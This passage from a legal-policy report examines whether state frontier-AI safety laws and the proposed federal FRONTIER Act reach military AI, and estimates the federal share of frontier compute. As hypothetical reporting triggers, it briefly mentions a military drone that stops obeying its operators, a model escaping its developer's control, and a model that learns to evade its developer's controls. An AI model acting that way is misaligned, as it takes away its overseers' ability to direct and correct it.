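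Whether the model conformed to its specification is also hard to decide. A specification might require correct identification in 99% of test cases, so the developer could argue that one error in the field is consistent with it. The family could respond that the model performed much worse in the conditions where the accident happened, or that the developer tested it badly. The outcome would probably depend on the test records.

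SB 53 could affect the duty to warn by making a developer assess and record risks. An assessment showing that a military model was easy to deceive would support the developer's defense if the developer had passed the finding to the department. Otherwise, it would be evidence that the developer knew of a danger and gave no warning. Amodei's emails telling the department that Claude was unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare are the kind of warning that would help a developer.

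### Work the government directed

*Boyle* concerns the design of equipment. A company that provides a service, such as running a model for military analysts, would instead invoke *Yearsley*, the 1940 river-works case, which protects contractors that carry out validly authorized work as instructed.

The Supreme Court has not extended this protection to contractors that exceed their instructions. In *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), the Navy had authorized a marketing company to send recruiting messages only to people who had opted in. The company messaged people who had not, so the Court refused to protect it. An AI company that skipped tests its military contract required would lack protection for the same reason.

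Even a contractor with a good *Yearsley* defense may have to go to trial. In *GEO Group v. Menocal* (2026), people detained at an immigration center in Aurora, Colorado, said the company had forced them to clean the facility without pay and had paid them $1 a day for other work. GEO argued that it had followed its federal contract. A trial judge disagreed, and GEO tried to appeal before trial. The Supreme Court held in February that it could not, because *Yearsley* gives contractors a defense to liability, not a right to avoid being sued. Rubenstein writes that a federal contract does not itself confer sovereign immunity.

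For an AI developer, waiting could mean years of litigation over training data and internal safety records. The government might step in to protect classified evidence, and could end some lawsuits by invoking the state secrets privilege. But the government decides whether to do either, so a developer can't count on it.

Two months after *Menocal*, the Court rejected a broader defense based on federal interests in warfare. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, an Afghan who worked for a subcontractor of the engineering company Fluor, set off a suicide bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, an Army specialist who confronted him, was severely injured. An Army investigation blamed Fluor for supervising Nayeb poorly, and Hencely sued the company for negligence. A federal appeals court had ruled that federal interests in warfare displaced his state-law claims.

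In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026), the Supreme Court reversed because the military had not ordered or authorized the conduct that Hencely complained about, so holding Fluor responsible would not contradict a federal instruction. The ruling makes it hard for an AI company to argue that state liability disappears because the military used its model in combat. The company would have to identify a federal decision that required or approved the conduct at issue.

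Under an "any lawful use" provision, a developer therefore gives up control over how the military uses the model without gaining the legal protection that precise instructions would bring. Service members generally cannot sue the government for injuries connected to their service, so they have a strong reason to sue the supplier. The department can reduce that risk under a 1958 law that allows it to cover contractors' losses from unusually hazardous work. A developer asked to remove safeguards could demand such coverage, or at least a written order specifying what to remove.

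## Attempts by the President and Congress to override state AI laws

Contractors, states and the Department of War could spend years in court over how far federal supremacy reaches. Congress could end most of that dispute by passing a statute that either displaces the state AI laws or preserves them. President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without a statute, through an executive order, lawsuits and a proposed agency statement. None of these efforts is specific to defense work, but each would affect it differently.

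### Executive Order 14365

In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). On December 11 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

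The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. That money comes from a $42.5 billion program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). States kept legislating anyway, and were doing so increasingly by June, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

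The order does not itself invalidate any state law. Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state law, and courts extend this to regulations that Congress has authorized. A President's instructions to his own officials don't normally have that effect.

The Supreme Court applied that limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States must reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners whom the authorities had not told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply. Texas refused to reconsider Medellín's case because its own rules barred his late claim. The Supreme Court sided with Texas, holding that Bush could not make the treaty obligation binding on the states without Congress.

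An executive order can displace state law when Congress has given the President power over the subject. In 1974 the Supreme Court threw out a state libel verdict against a postal union because an authorized executive order on federal labor relations governed the dispute. Such an order would have a stronger legal basis for military purchasing than for AI in general, because Congress has given the executive branch broad power over procurement. A valid Department of War regulation on how suppliers test their models could therefore do more to protect defense contractors from state AI laws than Executive Order 14365 does.

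The United States can sue a state to protect its operations without a new statute, as it did over North Dakota's liquor labels and Washington's compensation law for Hanford workers. The task force could claim that a state AI law obstructs a military program, but it would need evidence of the obstruction, such as a late delivery. New York's and Illinois's laws would be easier to challenge than California's because they have no clause giving precedence to federal contracts.

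### The administration's legal theories

The order relies on lawsuits, funding conditions, federal agencies and a request for legislation, not on a claim that a President can cancel state laws. One ground it gives for suing is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. A model trained in one state serves customers in all fifty, so a single state's rule can in practice govern the whole country. SB 53 is more exposed to this argument than New York's law because it has no express geographic limit.

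In 2023 the Supreme Court made it harder to challenge a state law over its effects in other states. It upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although almost all the affected farms were outside California. The Court held that large effects elsewhere do not by themselves make a law invalid, so long as it does not favor local businesses. SB 53, California's frontier-AI law, treats in-state and out-of-state developers alike.

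The order also raises the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that making it explain its views on catastrophic risk similarly forces it to state an opinion. California would answer that most of SB 53 asks for facts about a company's own product and procedures, which states have more freedom to require. The First Amendment is probably the administration's better argument against a transparency law. It doesn't depend on federal supremacy, so a victory would relieve developers of the law's requirements for both commercial and military work.

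On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the proposal treats federal regulation as implicitly displacing statutes such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Executive Order 14365 had asked the FTC to address state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The reasoning is that a company forced to change an accurate answer would be deceiving its customers, which federal law forbids.

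If a state law actually required deception, ordinary conflict preemption would defeat it. But a policy statement cannot create such a conflict, and courts decide for themselves whether one exists. In 2006 the Food and Drug Administration said that its approval of a drug's label displaced state lawsuits over inadequate warnings. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court declined to defer to that view and let a musician who had lost an arm keep her damages award. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told the FTC in July that the agency had no authority to preempt state law.

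The FTC's theory barely applies to SB 53, which does not require developers to change any output and itself forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The theory fits defense work even less well, because a model that behaves as the contract describes is unlikely to deceive the Department of War.

### The suits against Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. Colorado rewrote the act before any judge ruled, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. The new law relies mainly on notices. EPIC complained that it drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

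The administration therefore got much of what it wanted without a court ruling on whether its theories would defeat Colorado's original law. Such a ruling would have been an imperfect guide to SB 53 anyway, because rules against discrimination in hiring affect how people use a model, while SB 53 concerns how its developer manages extreme risks.

The reported federal suits concern only Colorado. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 account of the year's preemption fights mentions no suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. That is some evidence that nobody has brought a prominent one, but there could be a less publicized case.

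The White House has opposed at least one bill that closely resembled SB 53. Utah's HB 286 would have required developers with at least $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans, and it set a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. On February 12 the White House told a Utah Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the state Senate.

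On March 20 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework has no legal force, and the standard would require Congress to pass a statute.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a shorter but still broad override in a discussion draft released in June 2026. Hendrix (2026) writes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In a letter that month, 203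 state lawmakers warned that companies would use such wording to challenge many other state measures.

The sponsors then divided the draft into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*).

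The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows much of its language from the state laws, including the threshold of 10^26 operations and most of the definition of catastrophic risk. Developers would publish frameworks and transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. In several respects the bill is stricter:

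- A developer would have to report any loss of control of a model, or any theft of its weights, even if nobody was hurt.
- Penalties of up to $1 million a day per violation would apply to every frontier developer, including small ones.
- The largest developers would need a licensed outside verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.
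- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill also defines a large frontier developer differently, as a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A laboratory that trained frontier models mainly for the military might never reach the states' threshold of $500 million in annual revenue but could easily meet the federal test.

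### Defense work under the bill

The FRONTIER Act does not explicitly exempt federal agencies, military contracts or classified work. It excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, as SB 53 does, but a developer would still have to report a military drone that stopped obeying its operators.

An agency that trained its own model would probably fall outside the bill. The bill defines a frontier developer as an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which does not naturally describe the Department of War, and the Justice Department would have to enforce the duties against another part of the same government. States could not regulate the agency instead, because the bill does not waive federal immunity. The private operator of a federal laboratory fits the definition more easily, and it could not use the laboratory's immunity from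 state regulation to avoid a duty that Congress had imposed.

Under the bill, a developer that delivers a model under confidentiality obligations for national security reasons may postpone publishing its transparency report until it releases the model without those obligations. It must still send the report to the Under Secretary by the time of delivery. This suits a classified military copy better than SB 53 does, because the public would not see even a redacted report. It is somewhat unclear how the rule applies to a fine-tuned copy of a model already on public sale. A critic could say that the developer has already released "such model" openly, although the bill requires a separate report for a substantially modified version.

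Even with this rule, the Department of War would have to let the Commerce Department see a classified report. The bill also gives outside verifiers access to unredacted records. Developers can impose security protocols on verifiers to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, but this provision omits national security, which the parallel provision for annual auditors includes. A verifier without a clearance would presumably have to record that it could not examine the classified work.

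The bill has no equivalent of SB 53's contract-conflict clause, so a developer could not claim an exemption if a military contract required it to drop a safeguard promised in its framework. The developer could revise the framework first, as it can under SB 53, but the new version would have to meet federal minimum requirements, and the largest developers would also have to satisfy their verifiers.

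An emergency order under the bill could cause a dispute between the Commerce Department and the Department of War. If the Commerce Department found that a model used by the military was about to escape its developer's control, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the developer's deployment of it, and the bill gives the Secretary of War no veto. The order would bind the developer and anyone knowingly acting with it, but it might do little about a copy already running on the military's closed network. The Supremacy Clause would be irrelevant because both departments are federal.

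### Which state duties the bill would bar

Under section 9, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets.

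| State duty | Likely result under section 9 |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework and transparency reports | Barred |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Barred |
| Report critical safety incidents | Barred |
| Undergo Illinois's annual audit | Barred |
| File a disclosure statement in New York or Illinois | Probably barred as a registration tied to catastrophic risk |
| Follow the published framework | Unclear |
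| Avoid punishing whistleblowers | Probably survives, with less to report |

It is unclear whether section 9 would override the duty to follow a framework, because it covers disclosing and auditing the framework but not complying with it. Even if it didn't, a state would struggle to enforce a promise in a document it could no longer require. Whistleblower protection falls outside all three areas, and the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section to replace it. But an employee could hardly report a breach of state duties that no longer applied.

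California could also argue that SB 53's duties are not "new" under Obernolte's bill, because SB 53 took effect before he introduced the bill. The sponsors' summary suggests otherwise, but courts give more weight to a statute's text than to a summary.

Under the bill, states would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for those who use AI, protections for minors and control over their own purchases. California could therefore still have sued OpenAI for nuisance over the Hugging Face attack. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticized the June draft, supported the bill because of its narrower scope, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

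Section 9 also protects more companies than the bill regulates. It bars state duties on anyone who builds or owns an AI model, while the federal duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A specialist company that trained a smaller targeting or cyberattack model would owe no federal duties, and no state could make it publish a catastrophic-risk assessment. The Under Secretary could not correct this by regulation, because the bill allows raising the computing threshold but not lowering it. Unlike the June draft, section 9 has no expiry date.

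State attorneys general would keep a role by enforcing the federal act. They could opt in to receive incident reports and sue over violations, though a Justice Department suit over the same violations would put theirs on hold. A contractor sued by California would lose its best argument from federal supremacy, because the state would be enforcing a duty that Congress wrote, with a right to sue that Congress granted. The bill doesn't explain how a state official without a clearance would receive a report containing classified facts, although the Under Secretary may write rules for secure transmission.

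### Trahan's proposal for a federal floor

On November 19 Trahan published a new summary that replaced the bar in section 9 with "floor preemption". Federal law would set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force, just as the federal minimum wage lets states require higher pay. Her office said in a release carried by Targeted News Service that the full text would follow. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has proposed a floor in a separate Senate bill, according to Reed Smith's *Federal AI Activity and the Growing Tension Over State Preemption*.

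A federal floor might preserve less of today's state law than its supporters expect. If courts compared the laws duty by duty, California's 15-day deadline for incident reports would give way to the federal bill's 72-hour limit, and California's definition of an incident is also narrower than the bill's. Illinois's audit resembles the one in the bill. The floor would matter most for future state laws, such as any that adopted the independent testing and shutdown powers Governor Newsom has recommended.

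The phrase "more protective" is hard to apply to military models. SB 53 requires a public report, with secrets redacted, when a developer delivers a classified copy, while the federal bill lets the developer wait. California could call its rule more protective because the public learns more. The Department of War could argue that publishing anything about the copy makes the country less safe. Unless the text settles this, a federal floor that allows more protective state laws could bring back the conflict over secrecy that the introduced bill avoids.

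A federal law that set minimum standards and left stricter state laws in place probably would not let states control federal work, because *Goodyear* requires Congress to clearly authorize state regulation of federal facilities. A California order shutting down a military model would face the same constitutional objection with or without such a law.

The comparison below assumes that the rest of the bill stays as introduced.

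| Issue for defense work | State law as now | Bill as introduced | Bill with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report on a classified copy | Due by delivery, with redactions | Developer may postpone it after informing the Commerce Department | Postponed, unless a stricter state duty survives |
| Loss of control that injures nobody | No report | Report to the Commerce Department | Report to the Commerce Department |
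| Contract that contradicts a duty | California's act yields; the others have no such clause | No exemption | No federal exemption |
| Contractor's immunity argument | Available, but disputed | Little use against federal duties | Available against surviving state duties |
| Military model below 10^26 operations | Not covered, but states may extend their laws | Not covered, and states may not add catastrophic-risk duties | Not covered; states could probably add duties |

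### Where the bill stands

In September the FRONTIER Act was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to Saxena, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said a combined package could reach the floor in December. The bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Trahan may now advance her version without her fellow sponsor Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Broadband Breakfast reported on November 29 that she had not yet released the full text.

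Industry wants a uniform rule more than a minimum standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said on December 1 that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". Alan Butler of EPIC answered that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts.

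The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. That improves the prospects of a federal floor, but Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so supporters would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. The new House will also include Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, who favors federal safety standards with independent verification and whistleblower protections.

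## How much frontier development would be left uncovered

Congress hasn't settled who will regulate frontier AI, so the exemptions in state law and the Constitution still determine how much of it the states can regulate. No government has published an estimate of how much development those exemptions leave uncovered, and any estimate would depend on what counts as uncovered. A model that a federal agency trained itself would be exempt from the state laws entirely, whereas a classified copy of a commercial model might be exempt only from the requirement to publish a report. The share of frontier development free of every state duty is close to zero today, but the share free of at least one duty could include every military version of a commercial model.

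The federal share of frontier development is small, whether measured by money, computing power or the number of models trained. Its share of the danger could be much larger, but the evidence on that is limited. This comparison excludes all models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, because the state laws never covered them.

### Money

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), capped each of its 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI at $200 million. OpenAI's contract lasts two years, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). If the other three last as long, the four awards are worth at most $800 million, or $400 million a year.

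The companies earn far more than that from other customers. The Business Times, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026), put OpenAI's annualized revenue above $40 billion in August. Reuters, citing one source in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. Even if the department spent the full amount, the four awards would equal less than 0.4% of those two companies' combined revenue.

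Actual spending may be much lower than a contract's ceiling, which is the most the government can order. The department committed about $2 million of OpenAI's $200 million when it made the award. Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026) describes the same gap in the Army's 10-year agreement with the weapons company Anduril, which has a $20 billion ceiling. Anduril's president said of the agreement, "There's no money attached to it, this is just a contract vehicle."

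The 2025 awards are also out of date. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the department added deliverables to the original deals, based on more than 400 pages of contract documents the outlet obtained by suing. The government blacked out the descriptions of those deliverables. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, but officials didn't disclose the contract values, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026).

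A broader count gives a rough upper limit. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers every new federal contract from September 2023 to March 2026 whose description mentioned AI. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, or about $2.9 billion a year. The contracts' potential value was $91.8 billion, nearly all of it for the Defense Department, but that total has the same weakness as Anduril's ceiling.

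The $2.9 billion overstates frontier work because much of the money goes to companies that don't train frontier models. Palantir, which sells data and battlefield software, reported $809 million in US government revenue for the three months to June 2026, slightly more than the two-year maximum for all four frontier awards combined. But the count leaves out secret contracts and any whose description doesn't mention AI, so frontier developers' true total could be higher than the visible awards suggest.

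The industry's planned investment is a second point of comparison. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

| Federal sum | Amount | Compared with $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Four 2025 awards, yearly maximum | $0.4 billion | 0.06% |
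| All federal AI contracts, yearly average | $2.9 billion | 0.4% |
| "AI Arsenal" request for fiscal 2027 | $29.5 billion | 4% |
| All government-owned AI infrastructure requested for fiscal 2027 | $46 billion | 6% |

The last two sums are requests. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* says the AI Arsenal would consist of government-owned supercomputers in secure data centers at several sites. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* gives the $46 billion figure. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports a $4.2 billion procurement line for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, which had no funding in the two previous years. The three figures probably overlap, so adding them could count the same dollars twice.

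Congress may not provide much of the $46 billion, which is part of a $350 billion request that depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. As of October, the House had agreed to only $60 billion for defense through reconciliation, mainly for munitions and the cost of current conflicts, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). After Democrats won both chambers in November, analysts thought reconciliation would probably no longer be viable once the new Congress sat, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*.

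The budget's larger sums for autonomous warfare have little to do with frontier models. The budget of the department's autonomous warfare group would grow from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down a closely related $53.6 billion drone program. Of that, $44.8 billion is for drone purchases, counter-drone systems and logistics, and $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy", the part most likely to pay for AI software.

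The $725 billion is also an imperfect measure of frontier development. It pays for ordinary cloud services as well as AI, and Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* argues that even most AI computing serves other purposes. If only a tenth of the $725 billion supported frontier development, federal AI contracts would equal 4% of that tenth. But this overstates the federal share, because most of those contracts aren't for frontier development either. Judging by spending, defense probably accounts for about 1% of frontier development or less, unless classified contracts are much larger than the public ones.

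### Computing power

Immunity from state law is strongest when the government trains a model itself, so it matters who owns AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) classifies these systems around the world by owner. Companies' share of total performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest had mixed ownership or substantial government funding.

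The 15% is well above the share that federal immunity could protect, because it includes foreign governments and universities. It probably also overstates the public sector's share, since companies are less likely to publish details of their systems. On the other hand, agencies can rent computing from cloud companies instead of owning it, and a model that an agency's own staff trained on rented chips would still be a federal project.

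The gap between private and public computing has probably widened. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, estimates in *GPU Clusters* that the private sector's total has grown 2.7-fold a year and the public sector's 1.8-fold. If those rates continued for a year from the 2025 split of 80 units private to 15 public, the public share of the two combined would fall from about 16% to about 11%. According to separate Epoch AI data on chip ownership, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, leaving 29% for all other companies, universities and governments.

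Ownership shares don't show whether an agency could train a frontier model if it wanted to. That depends on how long its largest machine would need. A common unit for AI computing is Nvidia's H100 chip, which in practice performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, roughly 40% of its theoretical peak. The smallest run that makes a frontier model therefore takes:

10^26 operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 operations per chip per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

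A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the run would occupy about 96,000 chips for a month.

As of May 2025, the largest known publicly owned AI supercomputer was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Epoch AI calculated that it had less than a quarter of the performance of Colossus, xAI's largest cluster. Colossus then had about 200,000 H100-class chips, so El Capitan was equivalent to fewer than 50,000 and would need at least 58 days for the run.

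In October 2025 the Energy Department announced two additional machines for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, built with Nvidia and Oracle. Equinox will have 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and Solstice will have 100,000. A Blackwell chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

| Owner and machine | Approximate H100 equivalents | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, El Capitan | Under 50,000 | At least 58 days |
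| Energy Department, Equinox (announced) | 25,000 | 116 days |
| Energy Department, Solstice (announced) | 250,000 | 12 days |
| Anthropic, all computing, end of 2025 | Over 1 million | Under 3 days |
| OpenAI, all computing, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 41 hours |

These times optimistically assume that the whole machine works on one model at the same efficiency. El Capitan's main job is simulating nuclear weapons, and its laboratory would be reluctant to give it up for two months. The companies also couldn't combine all their data centers for one run, and they need most of their chips to serve customers.

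The comparison still shows that the 10^26 threshold is much harder for the government to reach than for the companies. El Capitan had less than 3% of OpenAI's computing power and could complete about six runs of that size a year if it did nothing else, compared with about 200 for OpenAI. Solstice would make a federal frontier model much more practical, although the companies are also expanding.

Both laboratories have private operators and are in states with frontier-AI laws, so either operator would probably have to rely on *Goodyear* to avoid state duties for a model it trained for a federal mission.

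### Models

No public record shows that a federal agency or laboratory has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or that a company has trained one solely for the government. A secret project is possible, but the chips it would need are hard to hide. A training run that large would displace months of scheduled work on the El Capitan supercomputer, or require a very large contract with a cloud provider.

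The military uses versions of commercial models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the department runs commercial frontier models on classified and unclassified systems, including some that developers have tuned for military users. The 2025 contracts provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. One document refers to "OpenAI Mission Models", models for national security work. All of this describes adapting an existing model.

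Such versions are awkward to count under state law, because an adapted copy of a frontier model is itself a frontier model, however cheap the adaptation was. Suppose that four companies each had five public frontier models and one military version. The military versions would make up four of the 24 models, or 17%, but none of the original training runs, because they were all adapted from commercial models.

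Training runs are a better measure of coverage than model versions for most of the state duties. A developer's tests for dangerous capabilities, its protection of the weights and its response to a model that deceives it begin before anyone adapts the model for a customer. Versions matter more for transparency reports and incident reports, because those duties arise from a particular deployment or accident.

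### Danger

A model that accounts for a tiny share of spending can cause a large share of the harm. Critics of military AI make this argument, saying that the military wants models that refuse fewer requests and that it connects its models to more dangerous systems.

The evidence on refusals comes from a contract document obtained by The Intercept. It defined OpenAI's Mission Models as having "minimal refusal rates". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". OpenAI said that the department had proposed the wording, the company had rejected it, and the signed contract omits it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The department says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

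The document is therefore good evidence of what the department wanted, but not of what it received. A February 27 contract update kept the heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything under it.

The evidence on sensitive systems is firmer. OpenAI's updated contract allows its engineers to work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. The Wall Street Journal reported in March, according to The Intercept, that the command responsible for the Middle East had used Anthropic's model in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. The department's fast-track purchasing program, Tradewinds, once sought products that promoted responsible AI and now seeks AI agents that help select targets, according to Infobae's *El Pentágono acelera sus compras de IA militar* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired.

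OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier deal for classified use. It published a clause in which the department accepts a ban on deliberately tracking people in the United States. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the models may run only in cloud networks, and that intelligence agencies can't use them without a further change to the contract. The cloud restriction makes it harder to put a model inside a weapon that has to work without a connection, but it doesn't stop officers from relying on the model's advice about what to strike.

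Military use could carry a large share of the risk even if it is a small share of all use, depending on how much riskier military deployments are than civilian ones. Suppose that military versions account for 1% of all use. If they were no more dangerous than other versions, they would carry 1% of the risk. If they were 20 times as dangerous, they would carry about 17%, and if they were 100 times as dangerous, about half. Nobody has measured how much more dangerous they are, so a 1% share by money doesn't show on its own that the risk is small.

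The multiplier could also be less than one for some risks. Military users are government staff and contractors on secured networks, so a criminal who wants help making a nerve agent is much less likely to be able to ask a military copy than a public chatbot. A classified network may also protect the weights better than a commercial data center does. The added danger is concentrated in cyber operations and in systems that can injure people if they malfunction.

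Defenders of the state laws also reply that the base model stays covered. The developer must still assess what the model can do, protect it from theft and follow its framework, whatever the military later does with a copy. This reply is persuasive about dangers that arise in training, such as a model that learns to evade its developer's controls. If the state laws prompt a developer to find that flaw in the public version, the military benefits too.

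This argument is less persuasive for dangers that arise from adaptation. Tests on the public version usually measure a model that refuses harmful requests, and the results may not apply to a copy that complies. Some developers also test versions without safeguards, which reduces this problem, but the laws don't require it. A test of the base model can't show what happens when somebody connects it to a drone. If the operation was lawful, the federal-activity exclusion removes much of the harm from the states' definition of catastrophic risk. People concerned about military accidents would still count any deaths, so for them the gap is larger than the statutes suggest.

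### If commercial companies remain the suppliers

The present arrangement is the easiest to assess. According to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the eight suppliers to the classified networks include OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Some of the eight mainly supply chips or cloud services. Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Secretary Hegseth that one, the start-up Reflection, had not released any model.

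Measured by spending or computing power, about 1% or less of frontier development would lose any coverage under state law, and almost none would lose all of it. The federal-activity exclusion, California's contract-conflict clause and federal secrecy law can each remove particular duties for a military version of a model, but none of them exempts the original training run.

The uncovered share wouldn't rise much if the Pentagon bought much more from the same companies. When Anthropic lost its Pentagon business in the dispute over military use restrictions, its models and its duties under state law remained much the same, and its government sales outside the military kept growing. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local organizations use Claude, by Anthropic's own count, and that an October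 agreement gives agencies a 40% discount. The agreement extends to sensitive but unclassified work, where developers would have few secrecy rules to cite against a state.

### If an agency trains its own frontier model

An agency that trained a model with its own staff would have the widest exemption, which would come from the statutes' definitions in New York and Illinois and from constitutional immunity in California. A private company operating a federal laboratory would rely on *Goodyear* for any exemption.

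One such model on today's federal machines would add one uncovered training run, using computing equal to at most a few percent of what a single large company controls. The AI Arsenal could add much more. Assuming, roughly, that each H100-class chip costs $50,000 with its share of the building and network, the full $46 billion would buy about 920,000 chips. They would have made up a quarter of the combined total if added to the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

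But the data centers would take years to build. If the two companies' computing grew 2.7-fold a year for two years, it would reach almost 20 million H100 equivalents, and the government's share would fall to between 4% and 5%. Only part of the government's share would go to training, since the department's stated purposes also include running models across the military. Even a fully funded AI Arsenal would leave more than 95% of this computing with companies that state laws can reach.

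The change would look bigger if measured by the number of frontier developers. Only a few organizations in the country train models at this scale, and one of them would have no obligations under the state frontier-AI laws.

### If a national project takes over frontier training

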